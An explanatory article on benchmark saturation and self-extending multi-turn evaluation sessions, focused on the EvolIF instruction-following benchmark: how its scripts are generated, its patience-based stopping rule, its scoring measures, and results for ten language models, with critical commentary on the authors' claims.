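# Evaluation sessions that lengthen while the model succeeds, and whether they resist saturation

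## What is a self-extending evaluation session, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks and a standard way of marking the answers, which researchers use to compare AI models. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the tasks are written prompts and the answers are text. One common type of benchmark measures instruction following, which means whether a reply does exactly what the user specified. Marking is simple when a short program can check the requirement, such as a word limit or a required keyword.

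*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample conversation from such a test. A simulated user asks for a happy-sounding song in support of a new school playground, then adds in the next message that the reply must start with the word "kids". The user moves on to a description of a restaurant, aimed at older readers, and later returns to the playground and asks for exactly 12 bullet points. Each of these checkable requirements is a *constraint*. One user message and the model's reply to it make a *turn*, and the whole conversation is a *session*. Constraints accumulate, so the final playground reply has to sound happy, start with "kids" and contain 12 bullet points. Under strict marking, a turn succeeds only if the reply meets every constraint in force, so a song with 11 bullet points fails even if it meets all the others.

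Most benchmarks fix the number of turns in advance. A *self-extending session* continues for as long as the model keeps succeeding by a stated rule, and ends after repeated failure. The result is how long the model lasted. The most fully worked-out example is EvolIF. Jia and colleagues, a group centred on the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, first posted it in November 2025 and published it at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. By default, an EvolIF session ends after three failed turns in a row. Until then, a generator of topics and constraints supplies the user's side of the conversation.

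Letting a session continue until the model fails makes small differences in failure rate easier to detect. Suppose one model fails one turn in 50, at random, and another fails one turn in 100. In a three-turn session, the weaker model finishes without an error about 94% of the time and the better one about 97%, a difference that takes many sessions to detect. If the session continues until the first failure, the weaker model lasts 50 turns on average and the better one 100.

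### Saturation

The narrow gap in the three-turn case is an example of saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that ceiling, they call it stagnation, and a new type of model may later separate the scores again. Human performance is not part of the definition, and models can all outscore people while still differing measurably from one another.

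Akhtar and colleagues measure the bunching with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the best model's score minus the fifth-best model's score, divided by the standard error of that difference. The standard error is roughly the gap that luck in the choice of questions would produce. The index equals 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Values from 0.7 count as high saturation and values from 0.9 as very high.

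Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is an example. On the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best scored 98.2%. They put the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is the 1.0-point gap divided by 3.4, or about 0.30, and the index is 0.92.

A standard error of 3.4 points is large for 500 questions because Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if the test had only the square root of 500, about 22, questions. They do this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the comparison. With all 500 questions, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, R would be 1.4 and the index would drop to 0.14, which is low on their scale. But the gap would still be below the customary threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so the five models are statistically alike on either calculation.

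Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with full test sizes, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of five. The order is therefore more reliable than the count, and the headline result that nearly half are saturated holds for one particular way of measuring saturation. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, a difference that was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with secret test questions did no better than public ones, although the sample contained only four with secret questions.

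The index also doesn't account for how close the top scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to keep them out of training data, had an index of 0.99 even though the best models scored only around 79%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted benchmarks by type of task and found the same split: on most writing tests the top models bunch well below full marks, while the saturated mathematics tests all have nearly perfect top scores. The difference matters for a self-extending session because having no last turn removes the maximum score but does not separate models that are equally good.

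### How short the fixed sessions are, and where scores stand

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind, and its sessions have a single turn. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program checks, according to *LIFT* (2026), a paper on training and testing instruction following. Later benchmarks added a few more turns. Jia and colleagues list three turns for Multi-IF, which extends IFEval's prompts into several languages, and averages of 4.14 for StructFlowBench and 6.96 for MT-Eval.

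These all date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer tests run longer. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations of four to ten user turns for its program-checked tasks, and *SEQUOR* (2026) has sessions of 50 turns.

The leading scores on IFEval are now nearly equal. In November 2026, the top five scores on LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which collects published results, were 96.8, 96.7, 96.5, 95.1 and 94.8. With 541 prompts, the formula of Akhtar and colleagues gives these scores an index of about 0.89. Even with every prompt counted in full, the two-point gap between first and fifth place is only about 1.6 standard errors. The gap is even less informative because developers measured most of the scores themselves and the settings differ from row to row (one developer averaged over four samples, another over five attempts).

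LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model with 1.7 billion parameters, is second on that list despite being tiny by current standards. A similar pattern appears in older data from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) gives HELM results for 66 models on four benchmarks. IFEval had the narrowest range, from 56.7% to 95.1%, and Grok-3 Mini led it, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro led both tests of expert knowledge. Among larger models, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 at 94.0% each. IFEval can still be used to identify poor instruction followers, since LLM Reference's scores go down to 6.2, but it is of little use for determining which of the good ones is best.

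High scores on IFEval don't mean that models have mastered instruction following. Xu and colleagues took their program-checked constraints from IFBench, a successor to IFEval that introduced 58 new constraint types because models had overfitted to IFEval's 25. Their best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model, met every constraint in only 48.4% of the tasks. Those tasks differ from IFEval's in several ways, so we can't attribute the drop to the extra turns alone. The drop does show that scores crowd together at the top of IFEval because the test is too easy to separate the best models.

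### Four usual remedies

The most obvious remedy is to write harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam did this with a large set of expert-level problems. Akhtar and colleagues gave it an index of only 0.22, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points on it in a single year. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that each round of replacement costs more than the last, because fewer and fewer experts can write a question that the best models get wrong. Their economic model assumes this rising cost, and they support the assumption with data on what such experts earn.

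Another remedy is to keep introducing new questions, as LiveBench does. This protects against memorised answers, but the index of 0.99 shows that new questions may not separate the best models if they are no harder than the old ones.

Test makers can also make the problem itself larger. *IFHierBench* (2026) nests constraints at four levels of depth, and the strongest of seven models scored just over 50% overall.

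The remaining option is to lengthen the session, either to a higher fixed number of turns, such as SEQUOR's 50, or with no fixed number.

### The complaints behind EvolIF

Jia and colleagues make three complaints about fixed-length tests. Most multi-turn benchmarks they surveyed stop before the seventh turn, and many stay on one topic, whereas real users drop a subject and return to it later. Some also give the model a ready-made conversation and mark only its final reply, so the model's own earlier mistakes can't affect later turns. The complaint about length was fair in 2025 but has lost some force since SEQUOR. The one about ready-made conversations still applies, since ComplexIF, from November 2026, also uses them and marks only the final reply.

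They also object that fixed tests saturate quickly. A benchmark with adjustable difficulty can be made harder, but evaluators must then run every model again, which Jia and colleagues call prohibitively expensive without giving a figure. With a self-extending session, test makers can add turns without retesting the models that have already failed. Only the models still going need further testing, so the added expense is limited to the strongest models, which a saturated benchmark can no longer rank.

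Their last complaint is that an accuracy figure can hide differences in the user's experience. Two models might each get seven turns right in a ten-turn session, one failing at turns 3, 6 and 9 and the other at turns 4, 5 and 6. A fixed test gives both 70%, but a person using the second model might well have given up after turn 6. EvolIF would end the second model's session there and let the first model continue past turn 10. Jia and colleagues take the idea from flow theory, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's account of deep absorption in an activity. In their reading, an absorbed user tolerates a small disruption but leaves after prolonged failure. They call the number of consecutive failures that ends a session the user's *patience*, and they want the test to measure directly how many turns a model can keep up.

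EvolIF simulates its users, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neither theory nor experiment has established how many failures a person will tolerate. They chose three as a practical default and describe the setting as "a flexible evaluation lens". An EvolIF result therefore measures how long a model lasts under a chosen rule. A study of real conversations would be needed to show how closely that rule matches when people actually leave.

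## How can a benchmark write a conversation with no fixed end?

Writing user messages by hand would soon become impractical for a session that can run to any length, and a language model improvising them might drift off the subject or make requests that no program can mark. Jia and colleagues instead have a random process decide what the user wants at each turn and record the decision as data, which a language model then turns into a message. The record lists every constraint in force, so marking a reply doesn't require interpreting the message.

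### Planning each turn

A session's *script* gives each turn a topic and a set of constraints. Each topic has its own set, which Jia and colleagues call an instruction, and the generator keeps that set when the user changes the subject.

The generator adds a turn in three steps. It selects a topic by continuing the current one, opening a new one or returning to an earlier one. It then adds, changes or removes constraints in that topic's instruction. Finally, it can alter the parameters of a constraint, such as the number of bullet points required. All three steps involve chance and depend only on the script so far, so the generator can repeat them indefinitely.

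The topics come from IFEval. An annotator removed the constraints from its 541 prompts, leaving only the tasks, GPT-4.1 supplied keywords for each task, and two more annotators checked the results. Random choices can also produce easy sessions, so Jia and colleagues discarded any script that averaged fewer than two constraints per turn over its first 20 turns.

### Keeping the demands compatible

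Adding constraints at random could easily produce an instruction that no reply can satisfy, such as one to write entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues sort the constraints into 12 groups and allow at most one from each group in an instruction.

No reply can satisfy two different constraints from the same group, so an instruction can include at most one constraint from each group. For example, all capitals and all lower case belong to the same group, so the user can switch from one to the other but never ask for both at once.

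A program checks nine of the groups:

- how the reply begins
- how it ends
- its format, such as JSON or Markdown
- capitalisation
- punctuation
- the number of bullet points
- length
- keywords that must appear an exact number of times
- forbidden keywords

The other three are emotion, style and the age of the intended reader. GPT-4.1 scores these from 1 to 10, and anything above 6 counts as a pass.

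The groups don't quite match the definition. Word count and paragraph count are both in the length group, although a reply can have 200 words and three paragraphs. The rule therefore excludes some combinations that a real user might reasonably ask for.

The rule also doesn't prevent conflicts between constraints from different groups. For example, one constraint might require the reply to be valid JSON while another requires it to begin with an emoji. No reply can satisfy both if the checking program parses the whole reply, though one could if the program parses only a block within it. Jia and colleagues describe no safeguard against such pairs and don't report how often they occur. Every model would fail a turn that contained an impossible pair, and would keep failing on that topic until the generator changed or removed one of the two constraints, so the session could end for a reason unrelated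 to the model's ability.

### Turning the plan into messages

Each session has one user style throughout. Jia and colleagues drew 500 synthetic personas at random from a public collection, and GPT-4.1 described in a few phrases how each would probably talk. The user in the playground conversation is "playful and animated, informal with trending slang, enthusiastic group-oriented".

That conversation opens with a new topic and one recorded constraint, a happy emotion. The language model turns this into a request for a song with "super happy vibes" that will make the school board want to dance. On the next turn, the generator continues the topic and adds a second constraint, the opening word "kids". The new message mentions only the second constraint, but the record now contains both.

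When the user moves on to the restaurant, that topic gets its own instruction, with older readers as its only constraint. The restaurant description needn't be happy or begin with "kids". When the user later says "Circling back to playground", the generator retrieves the stored playground instruction and adds the 12 bullet points to it. That message doesn't mention the opening word, so a model can find that requirement only by looking back through the conversation.

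An EvolIF score covers only the recorded constraints. The restaurant message also asks for a "totally weird" description, but the record doesn't include weirdness, so an ordinary description passes if it suits older readers. The quality of the song isn't scored either.

The language model that writes the messages gets different information depending on the type of turn. For a new topic, it receives the topic, its constraints and the user's style. When a topic continues, it also receives the previous instruction so that it can focus the message on what changed. When the user returns to a topic, the model has to make the return clear and give the new requirements.

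### Checks and costs

Two automatic checkers then examine each message. The topic checker looks for a concrete clue to the intended topic, and the constraint checker looks for keywords that correspond to the requirements. If a message fails, the language model tries again, up to three attempts, and after that a person reviews it.

The benchmark has 150 scripted conversations with 4,519 turns in total, or about 30 each. The constraint checker flagged 1.26% of the messages, about 57, and reviewers edited roughly 23 of those. The topic checker flagged 0.73%, about 33, and reviewers edited 10. In total, reviewers changed fewer than 1% of all messages. Most of the flagged messages were fine but used wording the checkers didn't recognise.

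Two annotators read 100 randomly chosen messages that had passed the checkers and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), or nearly one faulty message in a 30-turn session. If a message left out a new constraint, later messages might not mention it either, and the model would keep losing marks for a requirement it had never received.

Generating the whole set costs about 7 US dollars, or slightly less than 5 cents per conversation. Jia and colleagues extrapolated the total from five 30-turn conversations at GPT-4.1's prices. It excludes the annotators' time and the cost of running the models under test. Those five conversations needed only about 340 tokens of input per message (a token is a word or part of a word), far too few to include a long conversation. The cost of writing another message should therefore stay roughly constant, while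 the model under test must process a longer history at every turn.

Jia and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 as well as GPT-4.1 to write the messages, because a model might more easily follow requests written by a model from the same developer. They measured *stability*, the share of fully successful turns in each session, averaged over sessions. Three of the tested models, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were most stable on messages from their own developer's model, but in each case stability was less than one percentage point higher than with the next-best writer.

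Other differences were larger, such as DeepSeek-V3.2's stability of 47.9% with messages from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 38.1% with those from Gemini-2.5-Flash. We can't attribute that gap to wording alone, because the writers worked on different conversations with different user styles. Mixing three writers makes one model's habits less likely to determine the ranking, and the rankings of all ten tested models correlated strongly across the three sets.

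### What adapts and what stays the same

In the test that Jia and colleagues call "adaptive", only the length of the session adapts to the model's performance. The functions that produce the messages take the topic, the constraints and the style as inputs, but not the model's replies. Every model therefore gets the same requests in the same order, and a better model gets more of them before repeated failure ends the session.

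The conversations still differ between models, because each model's own replies remain in the history. If a model opens its song with "Children" instead of "kids", that mistake stays in the history and may influence what it writes later. But the user doesn't complain about the mistake, or answer if the model asks how old the pupils are. No message can ask for a shorter second verse either, because the script contains no information about the verses.

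EvolIF replaces the model's ready-made replies with live ones but leaves the user's side fixed, which partly undercuts Jia and colleagues' complaint about ready-made conversations.

### Users who react

A benchmark can instead use a simulated user whose next message depends on the model's reply. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) does this to test AI agents, which are models that can call external tools such as a sports database. In one of its 2,620 problems, the user has heard that "a big game" is coming up and asks when it is. The simulated user also has four details that the opening message leaves out: NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. If the agent asks which sport or team the user means, the simulated user supplies the relevant details. After the agent gives a final answer, the simulated user writes a follow-up request that builds on the conversation.

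The reactive user in ToolTurns tests whether a model asks for missing information and uses the answer, which EvolIF's script can't test. However, ToolTurns isn't self-extending, because every conversation has exactly three main requests whether or not the agent succeeds. A benchmark can have either a reactive user or an open-ended session without the other.

The drawback is that two agents may face different requests. A detailed first answer might prompt a harder follow-up than a vague one. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty they measure "mixes the agent with that user's choices". This would be a serious problem for a self-extending session, because one model's 20th turn could be much harder than another's, and comparing models by the number of turns completed would no longer be fair.

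Reactive messages are also harder to get right. In a separate set of conversations, Gholami and colleagues had a language model check 1,272 simulated user messages for 11 types of fault, including repetition and failure to take account of the conversation. It flagged 42.7% of them. The same model then rewrote nearly all of the flagged messages. Fixed rules detected 41.2% fewer defects in the new versions, and human annotators preferred them in 76 of 120 comparisons. The 42.7% isn't directly comparable with EvolIF's figures of around 1%, because EvolIF's checkers look only for the topic and the constraints. But a model that only has to express a known requirement has fewer opportunities to go wrong than one that has to invent the next request.

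Even the choice of model to play the user can change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the agent on 115 retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and varied only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Two other models playing the customer gave results in between.

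A simulated user can react to the agent and still be unrealistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more like one another and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when something went wrong. The paper concludes that simulation remains useful for fast, repeatable comparisons, but that claims about real users need separate tests with people.

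A reactive user can also favour one agent without anyone noticing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers altered a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but four existing sets of tests for simulated users failed to detect it. EvolIF avoids this risk because its user gives no feedback.

### A middle course

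*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine a planned conversation with a simulated user who reacts to the assistant. In the paper's trials, a language model improvising the user's part sometimes strayed from the scenario or revealed facts at the wrong time, while fixed templates couldn't adapt to the assistant's replies. *TurnFlow* therefore splits the simulated user into three parts. A language model reads each reply and records what the assistant did, such as asking a question or breaking a requirement. Fixed rules then choose the user's response, such as correcting the assistant or supplying a missing fact. Another language model puts that response into words.

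The scenario also contains a planned series of aims, which controls when the user introduces new facts and constraints. In one case, a beginner asks for help with a spreadsheet to track stock, then gradually asks for barcode scanning, links between several locations and demand forecasting. Finally, the user asks for a timetable to build the whole system in a couple of months, and a good reply must explain that this is unrealistic. Every model faces the same aims, but the messages can differ.

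The fixed rules make comparisons fairer, since two replies with the same effect on the conversation should lead to the same kind of response, but this isn't guaranteed because a language model still judges each reply's effect. TurnFlow also relies on carefully constructed scenarios, and when people audited 100 of them, 87 met all three quality criteria. Each scenario leads to one final request, and Chen and colleagues mark only the reply to that request. To make such a session self-extending, someone would have to keep generating new aims and mark the replies along the way. Both jobs are easier in EvolIF because its constraints are far simpler than these aims.

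A script has a clear advantage for measuring how long a model lasts, because a difference between two models can't come from the user having asked them for different things. A user who reacts to the model's replies is better for testing how well it clears up misunderstandings or responds to complaints.

### What can keep growing

An instruction can contain only one constraint from each of the 12 groups, so no reply ever has to satisfy more than 12 constraints, however long the session lasts. The usual number may be much lower, since the generator also removes constraints, but Jia and colleagues don't report it.

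The amount a model has to keep track of has no such limit. Every turn adds a message and a reply to the history, and the user can always open another topic with its own instruction. Five open topics could involve up to 60 stored constraints, although at most 12 would apply to any one reply. There are currently 541 topics, but test makers could add more. The tested model's context window, which is the most text it can process at once, would probably fill up before the topics ran out.

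The published scripts are also finite. The preprint by Jia and colleagues described the output as "an infinite stream of extensible dialogues", but the conference version calls it "continuously extensible". The later wording is more accurate, because the generator can always produce more turns but someone has to run it again when a model reaches the end of its script.

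## What ends a session, and how long did models last?

### The patience rule

The simulated user in EvolIF begins each session with a patience of 3. Every failed turn takes away 1, a successful turn restores the full 3, and the session ends when patience reaches 0. If Pₜ is the patience left after turn t, the rule is:

- Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ − 1 if turn t fails
- Pₜ = 3 if turn t succeeds

Jia and colleagues mistakenly swapped these two cases in their preprint, so the rule as written would end a session after three successes. The conference version has them right.

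Marking is strict, so a reply that meets seven of eight constraints reduces patience as much as one that meets none. Patience carries over between topics, so three failed replies in a row end the session even if each is on a different subject and misses only one requirement.

Since one success restores all the patience, the rule penalises only consecutive failures. A model that kept repeating fail, fail, succeed could continue forever with only a third of its turns right, while a model that got 40 turns right and then three wrong would stop at turn 43. Session length alone can therefore overstate how well an erratic model performed, so readers also need the number of successful turns.

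To support the idea that repeated failure drives users away, Jia and colleagues cite flow theory, the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity, and two studies of people's frustration with automated dialogue systems, from 2002 and 2025. Both studies examine how to detect frustration, the earlier one from the speaker's voice. They make it plausible that people give up after repeated failure, but they don't establish how many failures it takes, so three remains a practical default. Jia and colleagues also concede that a real user's patience sometimes grows during a conversation, whereas in EvolIF it can never exceed its starting value.

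### Scoring a session

Suppose a model produces the following session, where S is a successful turn and F a failed one.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | S | S | F | S | F | F | S | F | F | F |
| Patience left | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At turn 6 the model is one failure away from ending the session. It recovers at turn 7, then fails three times in a row. Jia and colleagues calculate six scores for each session and average each score over all sessions. The first four scores measure endurance in different ways.

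- **Length** is the number of turns before the session ends, whether or not they succeed. Here it is 10.
- **Successes** are the turns that meet every constraint. There are 4.
- **Longest run** is the largest number of successes in a row. It is 2, from turns 1 and 2.
- **Cumulative accuracy** adds up the share of constraints met on each turn, so a nearly correct reply earns most of a point. If every turn had four constraints and each failed reply met three of them, the total would be 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.75 = 8.5.
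- **Stability** is successes divided by length, or 4/10 = 0.4.
- **Recovery rate** is the share of failed turns that are followed at once by a success. Turns 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 are failures with another turn after them, and successes follow turns 3 and 6, so the rate is 2/5. Turn 10 doesn't count because nothing follows it.

Stability and recovery are both 0.4 here by coincidence. Stability cannot reach 1 in a session that runs to completion, because the session always ends with three failures. The maximum is 0.7 for a ten-turn session and gets close to 1 only when sessions are very long.

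There are also two conventional scores, which pool the turns from all sessions. One is the average share of constraints met per turn, and the other is the share of turns that meet every constraint. The second differs from stability in giving long sessions more weight. Suppose a model succeeds on none of the 3 turns in one session and 14 of the 17 turns in another. Pooling gives 14 successes in 20 turns, or 70%. Stability is the average of 0% and 82%, or 41%. A model that usually does well but sometimes fails at the start of a conversation will score much higher on the pooled measure than on stability.

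### How long ten models lasted

In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues tested ten models from ten developers on the 150 scripted conversations, with a patience of 3 and each model's default settings.

| Model | Turns | Successes | Longest run | Stability | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.32 | 14.09 | 8.80 | 66.40% | 29.09% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.36 | 11.41 | 7.17 | 60.81% | 27.50% |
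| MiniMax-M2 | 11.75 | 7.17 | 4.77 | 54.54% | 24.29% |
| Kimi-K2 | 10.16 | 5.99 | 4.13 | 48.43% | 19.52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.02 | 5.80 | 3.97 | 47.47% | 21.15% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 9.52 | 5.50 | 4.13 | 46.03% | 16.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.64 | 4.62 | 3.38 | 44.42% | 15.87% |
| Seed-1.6 | 8.21 | 4.20 | 2.95 | 39.43% | 15.90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.10 | 3.90 | 2.76 | 39.37% | 19.05% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.86 | 3.91 | 2.83 | 38.56% | 15.79% |

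GPT-5 lasted longest, at 19.32 turns on average, of which 14.09 were successful. The preprint's abstract describes it as "sustaining 14 turns", which counts only the successful turns. Gemini 3 Pro came second on every score in the table, nearly five turns ahead of the next model, MiniMax-M2.

Jia and colleagues describe the top two models' scores as double or even triple those of the models below them. That is roughly right for GPT-5's successes, which are about twice MiniMax-M2's and more than three times those of the weakest four, but not for stability, where the best model scores only 1.7 times as high as the worst.

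The number of failures per session (turns minus successes) hardly varies between models. It ranges from 3.95 for Mistral Large 3 to 5.23 for GPT-5, while the number of successes ranges from 3.90 to 14.09. A session ends after three failures in a row, so most models made only about one other mistake per session, and GPT-5 made about two. Nearly all the difference in session length therefore comes from how many turns a model gets right.

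Even GPT-5, the best model, met all the constraints on only 72.91% of turns, though it met 88.57% of constraints per turn on average. That gap is about what we'd expect if each turn had two or three constraints and the model failed each one independently, since 0.8857 cubed is about 0.69.

Recovery was below 30% for every model. Jia and colleagues blame this "widespread lack of resilience" for ending conversations early, and suggest training models on conversations that already contain mistakes, so that they learn to notice and correct them. But the rate is hard to take at face value, because the stopping rule ends each session on failures that count against the model and lower its rate. Comparing models is more informative. Llama 4 Maverick recovered more often than Grok-4-Fast (19.05% against 16.01%), although it got fewer turns right overall.

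Jia and colleagues recommend stability as the best single summary. In their example, Qwen3-235B and Grok-4-Fast have almost the same pooled success rate (57.88% and 57.77%), but their stability differs by 1.44 points, which the researchers attribute to Grok-4-Fast's weaker recovery. A difference that small could easily be luck, since increasing the number of sessions from 120 to 150 moved the stability of Mistral Large 3 by 1.74 points and that of GPT-5 by 2.02.

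### When sessions ended

An average doesn't show how much session lengths vary, so Jia and colleagues also plot a survival curve for each model, showing the percentage of sessions still running at each turn up to turn 50. Half of the sessions had ended by around turn 15 for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and by around turn 10 for the other models. GPT-5's average of 19.32 turns is well above 15 because some of its sessions ran much longer than the rest.

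MiniMax-M2 kept pace with the top two models at first. Its curve dropped sharply after turn 10, and by turn 15 it was no better than the models ranked just below it. This is the experiment's clearest example of a difference that appears only in longer sessions, since a ten-turn test might have put MiniMax-M2 level with GPT-5.

All the models' curves fell most steeply at turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12. Jia and colleagues interpret these drops as a "shared complexity ceiling", where models begin to lose track of the accumulated topics and constraints. The first drop has a simpler explanation. No session can end before its third turn, so every curve stays at 100% until then, and sessions that failed from the start can't disappear until turn 4. A model that can't meet the opening requirements will lose sessions at that point, however good its memory is.

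The stopping rule doesn't explain the drop at turns 11 and 12 in the same way. But every model received the same scripts, so a few unusually hard requests around those turns would produce a common drop even if models had no general limit on complexity. Many of the weaker models' sessions had also ended by then, so each remaining session had a larger effect on the decline relative to the number still running. Jia and colleagues don't test whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.

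### Which constraints models failed

The ten models found some constraints far harder than others. On average they met the following shares of the constraints in each group:

| Constraint group | Average met | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden keywords | 88.90% | 99.20% | 79.90% |
| Style | 85.07% | 89.20% | 79.30% |
| Emotion | 84.61% | 94.22% | 70.97% |
| Punctuation | 83.01% | 94.73% | 66.49% |
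| Opening of the reply | 78.27% | 88.56% | 67.15% |
| Ending of the reply | 77.46% | 90.74% | 60.38% |
| Bullet points | 75.53% | 86.52% | 49.42% |
| Format | 75.32% | 88.55% | 55.28% |
| Reader's age | 75.19% | 82.28% | 60.87% |
| Length | 65.88% | 80.42% | 56.13% |
| Capitalisation | 58.86% | 77.71% | 42.47% |
| Exact keyword counts | 35.57% | 90.67% | 9.27% |

A model can easily leave out a forbidden word, but using a word exactly four times is harder because the model has to keep count while writing everything else. Length, capitalisation and keyword counts are the hardest groups, and Jia and colleagues attribute this to the need to plan and keep track across the whole reply.

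The average for exact keyword counts combines two groups of models with very different scores. GPT-5 met 90.67% of these constraints, Gemini 3 Pro 80.60% and MiniMax-M2 66.92%. These three models also lasted longest. The next best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, met 29.58%, and four models met less than 12%.

This may explain much of the ranking. A constraint stays in a topic's instruction until the generator changes or removes it, so a model that can't count keywords may fail the same constraint several turns in a row. Grok-4-Fast failed keyword-count constraints 90.73% of the time. If its attempts were independent, three consecutive turns with such a constraint would end the session about 75% of the time. For GPT-5, the figure would be less than 0.1%. Grok-4-Fast was the best of the ten models at emotion and bullet points, but a reply that meets those constraints still fails if it doesn't also contain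 the required number of keywords.

Jia and colleagues conclude from the survival curves that the models differ in "not merely single-turn accuracy, but resilience to accumulating complexity". But the results for keyword counts suggest that much of the difference may come from one skill that a single-turn test could measure. We can't tell how much, because Jia and colleagues don't report how often each group appears in the scripts. Recalculating the session lengths without the keyword counts would help to settle this, though it would need some new turns, since many sessions would continue past the point where they originally stopped.

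The results for emotion, style and age depend on GPT-4.1, the only judge of those constraints. Jia and colleagues looked for favouritism towards GPT-5, which comes from the same developer, and saw no sign of it, because Qwen3-235B and Grok-4-Fast did better than GPT-5 on these groups combined. Another judge might still have been stricter or more lenient. When Xu and colleagues had three models judge identical replies in ComplexIF, switching judges changed a model's score by 5 to 9 percentage points but left the ranking nearly unchanged. The effect on EvolIF could be more complicated, because a stricter judge would also end some sessions sooner.

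### Changing the patience

With a patience of 1, the ten-turn session from earlier would have ended at turn 3, with two successes and a stability of 0.67. With a patience of 2, it would have ended at turn 6, with three successes and a stability of 0.5. The model's replies are the same in both cases, so a result is meaningful only when the patience is reported with it.

Jia and colleagues compared the three settings on all ten models. They discuss the results as conversation lengths, but their table lists cumulative accuracy, which is lower than the length unless the model meets every constraint.

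| Model | Patience 1 | Patience 2 | Patience 3 | Increase from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 11.19 | 17.11 | 2.4 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.40 | 9.16 | 14.11 | 2.6 times |
| MiniMax-M2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 9.19 | 2.4 times |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 7.82 | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.17 | 5.36 | 7.66 | 2.4 times |
| Grok-4-Fast | 3.53 | 5.20 | 7.29 | 2.1 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.82 | 4.50 | 6.32 | 2.2 times |
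| Seed-1.6 | 2.60 | 4.20 | 5.78 | 2.2 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.02 | 3.65 | 5.21 | 2.6 times |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.33 | 3.91 | 5.45 | 2.3 times |

GPT-5's lead over Llama 4 Maverick grew from 5.01 to 11.90. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that extra patience especially helps models that are good at correcting themselves. But all the scores more than doubled, so the gaps between them would have grown anyway. In relative terms GPT-5's lead shrank slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3 times Llama 4 Maverick's score. Gemini 3 Pro's results give the claim some support, since it had the second-highest recovery rate and the largest relative gain. But GPT-5 recovered most often and had a smaller relative gain than Llama 4 Maverick.

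In the preprint's first version, Jia and colleagues report the actual lengths, though for a smaller test and a slightly different set of models. With patience set to 1, 2 and 3, GPT-5 lasted 8.04, 14.08 and 18.54 turns, and Llama 4 Maverick lasted 4.10, 7.08 and 9.64. GPT-5 lasted almost twice as long at every setting.

Patience had little effect on how the models ranked. The exception was Grok-4-Fast, which was fourth with a patience of 1 and sixth with a patience of 3. It made its first mistake later than Kimi-K2 or Qwen3-235B, judging by cumulative accuracy, but was less likely to recover from it. Someone who needs a few turns without errors might prefer Grok-4-Fast, while someone who can tolerate mistakes might prefer the other two.

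A benchmark can use more than one threshold. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) argue that no single threshold fits every user, and their test of coding agents, *EvoWeb*, averages results over a range of tolerance levels. EvolIF could do something similar for any patience up to 3 without extra runs. Its simulated user doesn't react to failures, so a session run with a patience of 3 already contains the results for 1 and 2.

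### How far to trust the ranking

A set of 150 sessions is small for this field, where benchmarks often have 500 or more prompts. To check whether it was enough, Jia and colleagues recalculated stability with 30, 60, 90 and 120 sessions. Scores from the smaller sets correlated at 0.98 or higher with the full results, and they conclude that the overall hierarchy stabilizes with as few as 30 sessions.

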